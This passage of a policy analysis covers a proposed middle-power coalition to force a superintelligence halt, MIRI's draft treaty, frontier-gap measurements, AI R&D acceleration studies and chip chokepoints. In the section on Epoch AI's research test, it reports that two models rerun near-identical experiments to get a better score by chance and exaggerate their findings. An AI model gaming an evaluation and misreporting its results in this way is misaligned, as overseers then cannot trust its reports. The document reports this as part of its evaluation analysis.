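A third frontier developer would add a competitor to the race without stopping it. Amadori and colleagues, researchers at the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, want other states to stop the race instead. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, concluded that a middle power acting alone could do little except ally itself with a superpower and hope. They now propose that middle powers form a coalition, without the consent of the United States or China, and put growing pressure on both until they accept inspections and give up developing superintelligence.

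No such coalition exists. If one succeeded, it would affect the pace of AI development more than any bargain or joint project that other writers propose. Leicht opposes the plan but calls it "admirably honest" about what forcing a halt would take.

### How the pressure would build

The proposal assumes a system of inspections that would show whether a country was secretly working towards superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues would take that system from a draft treaty written by others. Their own contribution is a way to make unwilling countries accept it.

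Coalition members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. American developers would lose customers in member countries, and American chip companies would lose suppliers there. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by limiting trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

Members would also agree in advance on a series of red lines for AI research, each with a penalty. A country that crossed the first would face tighter export controls. Crossing later ones would bring targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The country could end the penalties by accepting inspections.

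In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence. This would stretch international law a long way, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers already disagree about whether a state may strike first against an army about to invade.

Finally, all members would impose each penalty at the same time. The target would know the penalty for crossing a red line, and would find it harder to punish whichever country had moved first. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that coalitions where every member has a veto move only as fast as their least ambitious member. Agreeing on penalties beforehand also avoids this weakness. But somebody would still have to decide whether a country had crossed a line. That is much harder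 to tell with AI research than with a nuclear test, and a reluctant member could always ask for more evidence.

### The 20 per cent threshold

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, a government could sign at little risk, showing that it was willing to act without starting a trade war on its own. Amadori and colleagues consider the threshold high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without a superpower signing.

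Together, the EU and India would meet both conditions, but neither would alone. The shares in this table are approximate and based on 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5.5% | No |
| India | 3.5% | 18% | No |
| EU and India | 21.5% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 31% | 10% | No |

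The EU–India group meets the GDP threshold so narrowly that it would fall short if Germany, France or Italy stayed out. The last group includes the most important chip suppliers outside the United States, but it has too few people. Adding Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico would bring its population to almost exactly 20 per cent. India would therefore be very hard to replace, and it could demand major concessions in return for signing or for refusing to sign.

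The threshold also gives almost no weight to the countries that matter most for AI. Taiwan has less than 1 per cent of the world's GDP and about 0.3 per cent of its population. An EU–India coalition could take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and its one major chokepoint would then be the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. Withholding those machines would hamper new factories, but American companies could still train models on the chips they had and buy more from plants already running in Taiwan.

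Taipei Times (2026) argues that a united middle-power alliance could rival the influence of the United States and China because each member has a strength, such as energy for Canada, natural resources for Brazil and Australia, and finance for Britain. Few of those strengths would stop a training run, though they would help in an ordinary trade dispute. The EU and India could also close their large markets to American AI. This would cost developers revenue and worry their investors, but a developer short of chips could use them to serve customers elsewhere, while European and Indian companies would immediately lose access to the best models.

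A coalition that barely met the threshold could thus make the race more expensive and perhaps somewhat slower. To threaten a halt, it would also need Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, all of which rely on the United States for defence.

### When a superpower would join

Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow, because each new member would increase the benefits of joining and the harm of staying out. Eventually, the rivalry between the superpowers would also help it grow. If China joined, the United States would face its main rival and many of its trading partners together, and China would be in the same position if the United States joined. Whichever joined first could therefore do great damage to the other, which would then have to join too.

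A coalition can force a halt only if isolation would stop a superpower that stays out. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence first is worth 10 to a superpower and losing is worth 0. If both stay out, each has an even chance of winning and loses 1 to sanctions, so its expected payoff is 4. If both join, each gets 6. If only one joins, the other still builds superintelligence with probability *s*. If it succeeds, it gets 10 and the joiner gets 0. If it fails, it gets 0 and the joiner gets 8, because the joiner's rival is isolated.

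| What the two superpowers do | Isolation usually works (*s* = 20%) | Isolation usually fails (*s* = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay out | 4 each | 4 each |
| One joins, the other stays out | 6.4 for the joiner, 2 for the other | 1.6 for the joiner, 8 for the other |
| Both join | 6 each | 6 each |

When isolation usually works, a superpower does better by joining, whether its rival stays out (6.4 instead of 4) or joins (6 instead of 2). This is the tipping point that Amadori and colleagues predict. When isolation usually fails, a superpower does better by staying out whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a superpower should join first only if *s* is below 50 per cent. Between 50 and 60 per cent, it should join only if its rival does, and above 60 per cent it should stay out.

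The coalition's leverage shrinks as the race goes on, because a superpower that already has its chips and is a year from superintelligence might finish even if it were completely isolated. Amadori and colleagues accept this. They think a superpower that believed total victory was close would tolerate enormous temporary costs, and that economic measures might then no longer be enough.

A coalition would put more pressure on China if the United States joined than it would put on the United States if China joined. With the United States as a member, the coalition could deny China most of the compute it lacks, whereas the United States already has so much compute that it might well finish alone.

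Fear of the technology could matter more than sanctions. Suppose both superpowers believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the winner would lose control of its system, which reduces the value of winning from 10 to 5. Joining is then the better choice even if isolation fails 80 per cent of the time, although the margin is small (1.6 against 1.5) when the rival stays out.

### Starting with the superpowers

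*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with the United States and China, which Amadori and colleagues leave until last. Amadori and colleagues also suggest this draft agreement as a source for the inspection system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's David Abecassis is not the Abecassis of the Blueprint.

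Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A halt therefore needs to start with the United States and China and later include nearly every other country.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to mark the frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

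Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of the permitted size would reach a level of ability that now takes a hundred times as much compute. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance.

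An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement and take its main decisions by consensus. It could admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Members outside the council could request inspections and suggest amendments, but the council would decide. In a separate post, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants because of their place in the chip supply chain. Under this plan, a country that controls a chokepoint would have some claim to a say, whereas the coalition's threshold gives much more weight to large populations.

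Third countries might also gain a new kind of influence by hosting important AI infrastructure that belongs to the two superpowers. Scher and colleagues mention this as one way to discourage withdrawal from the agreement, because the host country could confiscate the infrastructure if its owner left.

MIRI's plan offers a hesitant country more than a coalition of middle powers would. Members would get access to supervised compute for safe uses, and MIRI expects the richer founders to pay most of the early monitoring costs. A coalition without the United States and China would have no frontier models and few AI chips to share, so its main way to persuade countries to join would be the threat of leaving them out.

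But MIRI's plan requires Washington and Beijing to want a halt already, and Scher and colleagues say the two governments don't. The researchers suggest working up to a halt in stages, beginning with a joint declaration and exchanging information. Washington and Beijing have at least issued a joint statement, though China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes it as brief and non-binding.

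Miotti, one of the coalition's designers, has since made a proposal that also starts with a superpower. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international prohibition. He suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that refuse, but does not claim a right to use force. He was writing mainly for American readers, so this approach may reflect his audience more than a change of mind.

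Both plans require governments to accept extensive outside monitoring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that they would accept enough, and suggests that it may be easier to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders than to limit what it can do. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a freeze collapses as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. It prefers rules that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. Such rules are easier to keep, but they would do little to slow the race. Scher and colleagues would address suspicion by allowing inspections at 24 hours' notice and letting each superpower make its own checks.

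### Keeping the members together

Leicht thinks the coalition would fall apart. He describes it as a strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", meaning that a government could not back out without embarrassment and would gain a lot by abandoning the others. Washington could again offer members separate deals. It could even do so before the agreement took effect, by approaching whichever country would take the total past 20 per cent.

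A commenter raised the same problem in an online discussion of the proposal. Amadori called it "a good point" that he and his colleagues had not had time to address in their first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join, as they would in Leicht's plan for a joint frontier project.

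Amadori relied more on conviction than on penalties. He argued that it would be hard to tempt a government to defect if its leaders believed that, even in the best case, superintelligence would let the United States dismantle their state. This is a good answer only for governments that hold this belief, so the coalition depends as much on changing what governments think as on how the agreement is designed.

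Miotti reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of extinction from superintelligence and called for binding limits. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations that September to rein in the race. But a warning carries little risk for a politician, while an embargo on the United States could make a country much poorer. After the American cut-off in June 2026, allied governments asked for more access to frontier models, evidently more afraid of going without them than of the dangers they pose.

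Amadori thinks awareness campaigns could change this, because most people don't know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and wouldn't like it if they did. His co-author Alfour is less hopeful about the near term. In another discussion, he wrote that he now found it "quite unconceivable" for one country to take the lead alone, although he thought a G20 country could have done so in the past. Several countries could start a coalition together, but someone would still have to invite them.

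In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI expects fear to bring even enemies together, and compares a halt to the alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Churchill embraced that alliance despite his lifelong hatred of communism, which shows that rivals can cooperate against a greater danger. But by then Germany had already bombed British cities and invaded the Soviet Union, so neither government needed persuading that the danger was real.

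Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. That would be a problem for the coalition, because trade restrictions work best early. By the time a crisis was severe enough to convince governments, a superpower might already be far enough along in AI development to finish without foreign trade.

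Leicht thinks the plan would also deepen the backlash he fears against AI safety advocates, because Americans would see foreigners trying to control their economy without their consent.

### Threatening force

Both proposals include force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues would require members to try other measures first, except in an emergency. Members would also have to explain their actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Amadori would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never had to carry out any of its threats. He hopes economic pressure would slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to strengthen their military deterrence.

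Some strategists think that rivals could deter each other without a treaty. A state close to superintelligence would hold back because it would know that its rivals might sabotage or attack the project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides this argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, the second is that China would then act forcefully enough to delay American development by at least six months, and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance and each of the others 60 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, so the chance that all three hold is about 25 per cent.

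The argument is plausible because few governments value anything above their own survival. But China might fear American retaliation, or believe it could catch up and never fall dangerously behind. There is also no obvious moment to act. Delaney notes that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that a state could begin with limited measures to show what it would not tolerate. The coalition's agreed red lines would also help, provided its members could find out what was happening inside American and Chinese laboratories.

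A coalition of middle powers would find all this harder than China would. Many of its likely members are American allies with American troops on their soil, and few have nuclear weapons, so the US would have good reason to doubt that they would ever attack it. MIRI doubts that deterrence is enough even among great powers, because some leaders and companies will find superintelligence too tempting. It wants countries to make superintelligence impossible to build, which might require them to use force if threats failed.

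Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on what a halt would prevent. Delaney accepts that people will disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time. Someone who thinks the developers will probably succeed has little reason to threaten anybody, but someone who expects extinction may accept a great deal of danger to stop them.

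The threat could also speed up the race. A superpower that saw the coalition approaching 20 per cent would have reason to stockpile chips and try to finish before the penalties took hold. It might also hide its most advanced work, which would make any later agreement harder for inspectors to verify.

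## How large the leaders' advantage will become

How much other states can do depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developers get. If the best models pull away from the rest, a country that loses access to them has no good substitute, and one that starts late is unlikely to catch up. If cheaper models keep following a few months behind, a country can refuse bad terms for access to the best models and still have capable AI.

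### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 paper by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sorts possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier gap. The gap is the difference in capability between the best models and the best cheap or open-weight ones. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three scenarios fit the remaining combinations. The last three columns of the table are inferences from these two variables.

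| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Likely winners | Likely losers | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States and, for a time, its main chip suppliers | Countries with nothing the leaders need | Spectators for most states, bargaining for suppliers |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Allies that Washington trusts | Countries it doesn't trust | Building together |
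| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise quickly around AI | Countries that adapt slowly | A halt, if fast progress is dangerous |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that use AI well | Developers that paid heavily for a small lead | Bargaining as customers |

Chokepoint World would come about if better performance kept requiring huge amounts of compute, American companies stopped rivals from copying their models and methods, and export controls preserved the American lead in chips. Washington would then have the means and a motive to ration the best models. It did so briefly in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy thinks the best protection for some middle powers would be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant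 to cut them off.

In Tiered Access, slower progress would give a joint project time to reach the frontier, and the leaders' large advantage would make the frontier worth paying for. In Adopt for Advantage, the same project would waste money because customers could choose among many good models. Transform or Die is harder to match with a single view. Almost any country could get powerful AI, so a guarantee of access to American models would be worth less. But if fast progress is dangerous, a deal among a few leading developers wouldn't contain the danger for long, and a halt would have to cover nearly every country.

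The speed of AI progress and the size of the leaders' advantage affect each other. Methods that need enormous amounts of compute could speed up progress and widen the lead of whoever has the most chips. The world could move from one scenario to another within a few years, so a country that commits to one may have to change course.

### How far behind the followers are

Analysts measure the gap in two ways. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts how many months the followers take to match the leaders' earlier scores. Others compare scores on a single date, as in the measurements reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

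| Comparison | Period | Method | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | Months behind on Epoch's index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Months and points behind on Epoch's index | 4 months or 8 points on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models | June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
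| Chinese and American models | October 2026 | Percentage gap | About 3% | China Daily |
| Best Chinese and best American model | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points (47 against 65), or 28% | Huxiu |

Although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the two Epoch figures are compatible because the seven-month average covers a much longer period and includes the 14-month lag. The gap for open-weight models may have grown slightly, since Epoch AI earlier put them three months behind.

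The percentages are much harder to reconcile. China can't have gone from 3 per cent behind to 28 per cent behind in two months, so the tests must measure different things. A percentage gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. If one model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and another answers 94 per cent, they look almost equal, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company, has made its index harder to prepare for. Questions it keeps private now count for 60 per cent of the score, and complex tasks for AI agents count for 55 per cent (a question can belong to both groups). Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, so the index is probably now a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. When developers choose their own tests, the selection can favour their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US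 Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), counts the results that the Chinese company Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model in July. Kimi beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, which would put it close to the American frontier if the selection were neutral.

The new weights explain only part of the jump in the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best Chinese model had been four points behind in January. In just over a month before the December ranking, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap therefore probably grew in autumn 2026, but American developers had just released new models, and one strong Chinese release could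 reverse much of the change.

Price also matters, because the frontier gap is between the best models and affordable ones. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. At those prices, the best cheap alternative to an expensive American model is another American model, which saves a customer money but does not protect it from action by the US government.

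### Copying and hidden leads

Chinese developers owe some of their progress to American models. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The weaker model can gain skills without its developer repeating all the research that produced them. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it is better for following a leader than for overtaking one.

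This complicates any forecast of what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the abilities China develops with its own compute, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models in Chinese research. They single out distillation because its effect may be large and American companies could do more to prevent it.

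If most Chinese progress is homegrown, a Chinese company might overtake American ones a few months after they paused. If most of it comes from copying American models, Chinese progress would slow too once there was nothing new to copy. China would then take longer to catch up than the roughly six months MIRI estimates, and Washington could hold back for longer. That dependence would also hurt middle powers, because an American crackdown on distillation would weaken the open-weight models they rely on as a reserve, even if Washington never cut off their own access to American models.

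The published gaps also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. METR, which evaluates frontier models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June (*Progress Report*, 2026). Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best released American one, and an American company has a better model that it will release in three months. The Chinese model is then about ten months behind the American frontier, unless its developer also has a better unreleased model.

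Foreign customers care mostly about released models. Internal models matter more to the argument that a lead compounds, because developers can use them to speed up their own research.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could do a whole AI research project by itself. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of improving a model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

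Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training down. The part of its method that followed the rules achieved 15 per cent for the same training time, apparently by borrowing from older methods. Fable's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and both exaggerated their findings in their reports.

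Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, already knew of the human method and still failed to match it. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the full paper. The models therefore had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a similar outcome, in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished research projects but the original researchers rejected the results.

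METR studied the overall speed of progress at one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

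METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index for its main measurement. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. If Anthropic is right, its secrecy also helps to keep the frontier gap wide.

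Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast. In a simple model where finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and compute for experiments, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

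Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But her estimate depends heavily on the starting figure for how much AI has sped up overall progress. If that figure were only 1.3 times, the same calculation would give about 2.6 times as much labour, before the allowance for harder ideas. People are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them, so the staff reports give this rough estimate only modest support.

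Epoch's and METR's results can both be right. An AI that writes code, runs experiments and checks data can make a human researcher much faster and still fail when it has to choose the ideas and judge the results alone. Anthropic may also have been using better models than the ones Epoch tested. But even the newest released models have clear limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

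### The time left to act

The disagreement matters most for forecasts of when AI will replace human researchers instead of helping them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

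Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of such a researcher before 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported almost no change in their forecasts. Their most aggressive model put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November below 4 per cent. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also to check the measurement.

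Several methods support the new dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when it includes the figure of 1.7. These results are mostly not independent, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The group's earlier record is also a reason for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

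Other forecasts are less dramatic. FutureSearch gives Google DeepMind roughly a 30 per cent chance of reporting by the end of 2027 that its models have reached one of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Google lists Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither. Anthropic may be closer to its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

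Even a 1.7-fold acceleration would widen the gap considerably if only the leader had it. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind and continues at the old speed. After a year, the leader is more than 15 months of old-speed research ahead, but the Chinese developer has reached a level the leader reached only nine months earlier. Measuring the gap in calendar months can therefore make it look almost stable when it is growing fast. The gap would grow more slowly if Chinese developers used AI to speed up their own work, and theft could close much of it at once. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

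If the November forecasts are right, most plans to build an alternative will come too late. Europe's new laboratory will have only just started work, and neither Europe's gigafactories nor a joint project like Leicht's will be ready. A coalition would have to form and apply pressure within months. Countries that already supply something American developers need could still act in time. If AI helps researchers for several more years without replacing them, all these plans have a better chance.

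Several measurements in 2027 could help to settle the question:

- **The gap on private tests.** A Chinese and open-weight lag of more than a year, on an unchanged index, would favour the spectator view for most countries and make chokepoints more valuable. A lag of about four months would favour customers who want to bargain.
- **Chinese progress after a crackdown on distillation.** If Chinese models kept pace without American answers to learn from, an American pause would give China a real chance to overtake. A halt would then need Beijing's agreement from the start.
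- **The speed of research at other companies.** A repeat of METR's study at OpenAI or Google could show whether Anthropic is unusual. A figure near 1.3, together with a persistently large gap, would be the best news for a joint project. A figure near 3 would strengthen the case for a halt but leave less time for sanctions to work.
- **Research without human help.** Epoch plans to repeat its experiment. A model that matched an unseen human method would remove one of the main reasons to doubt the November forecasts. Epoch has also rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. Higher ratings for choosing and judging ideas would matter more than further gains in coding.
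- **The delay before release.** If American companies kept their best models internal for longer, contracts for access to released models would be worth less, even if the public rankings barely changed.

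## Whether suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools can use their position

A country that wants to influence AI in 2027 has little time to build anything new, but the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea already make things that frontier developers cannot do without. Each could hold up production of advanced AI chips. Doing so would also hurt the country itself, because its companies need American technology, American customers or Chinese sales.

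### What each supplier controls

The shares in this table are approximate figures for 2025, and the times are rough estimates for a complete cut.

| Chokepoint | World share | Time until chip output falls | Time to replace | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines (ASML) | All EUV, nearly all advanced DUV | About a year, or less if servicing stops too | About a decade for EUV | American light sources and parts, Chinese sales |
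| Japanese light-sensitive chemicals and coating machines | About 90% | A few months, once stocks run out | One to three years for chemicals, longer for machines | American protection, Chinese sales |
| Taiwanese manufacture of the most advanced chips (TSMC) | About 90% | About three months | Three to five years | American customers, design software and arms |
| South Korean high-bandwidth memory | About 80% | Up to three months | Two to four years | American customers and protection, its own factories in China |

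ASML's position depends on the physics of light. The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is roughly *k* × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* covers the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, and put water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and most have an NA of 0.33. If *k* is 0.3, the DUV machine prints lines about 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

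A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times to fit new lines between the old ones. This works, but it costs more and spoils more chips. Chinese factories make Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+.

ASML's EUV machines are very hard to copy. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and steers that light with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML needed about two decades to turn the idea into a product, and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they had, so new factories would be affected first.

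Japanese suppliers could stop existing factories too. Every wafer needs photoresist, a chemical that hardens or dissolves where light hits it, and factories hold only limited stocks because it spoils. A chipmaker can find another photoresist supplier, but it has to test the new product for months or years before using it in production. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that spread photoresist on wafers. The Japanese government has unusually direct control over one of these suppliers, because a state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024.

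A halt at TSMC would hurt American developers most. Wafers take roughly three months to pass through a leading-edge factory, so deliveries would end soon after the last ones came out. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to their processes and wait for them to add capacity. TSMC's plants in Arizona would reduce the loss, though they still make only a small part of its output. TSMC also affects the pace of AI by deciding how many factories to build, but it makes that decision for commercial reasons.

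High-bandwidth memory is the easiest of the four to replace, because the American company Micron already makes some. But Micron could not quickly quadruple its output, and an AI processor without this memory is useless for frontier work. The two South Korean producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, earn much of their profit from American AI companies. They also run large memory factories in China, which both the US and Chinese governments could disrupt.

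### The Dutch controls before 2026

The Netherlands has used its chokepoint more than any other middle power, nearly always at Washington's request. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. After an agreement with the United States and Japan, it required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines from September 2023. Japan had imposed controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licences to two older DUV models, which Washington had already restricted under its own rules.

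Dutch controls on ASML's sales have slowed Chinese AI developers, who train with less compute than they would have if the company had sold freely. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, Chinese factories get fewer usable chips from each wafer, which helps to explain why Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's. American controls on other tools and on memory also contributed, so the Dutch share of the effect is uncertain.

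The United States bears much of the responsibility for the ban on exporting ASML's EUV machines to China. Had the Dutch refused in 2019, the United States could have threatened to withhold the machines' American-made light source. Dutch cooperation made the ban easier and friendlier but may not have been essential. The Netherlands acted more independently on the timing and scope of later controls. It began requiring licences for DUV exports almost a year after the American controls of October 2022, and it never stopped ASML from maintaining machines already in China.

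Chinese companies used those gaps. IO+ reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. The Netherlands therefore slowed China by refusing it EUV machines but then let it partly catch up by allowing DUV sales, and only the DUV decision went against what Washington wanted.

### What the MATCH Act would do

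In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gaps in export controls. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill's supporters consider this dangerous, and also unfair because American companies lost business under controls that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

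The text of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it, sets out a timetable:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover. Meanwhile they ask allies to ban sales and servicing themselves.
2. Within 150 days, they tell Congress whether each supplier country has complied. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking verifiable steps to comply.
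3. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls directly to the ally's equipment.
4. The department may lift those controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

The third step is an extraterritorial rule, a law that one state applies to firms in another. The bill would apply to any foreign product that has any American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine fits that definition. If ASML disobeyed, the US government could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American parts.

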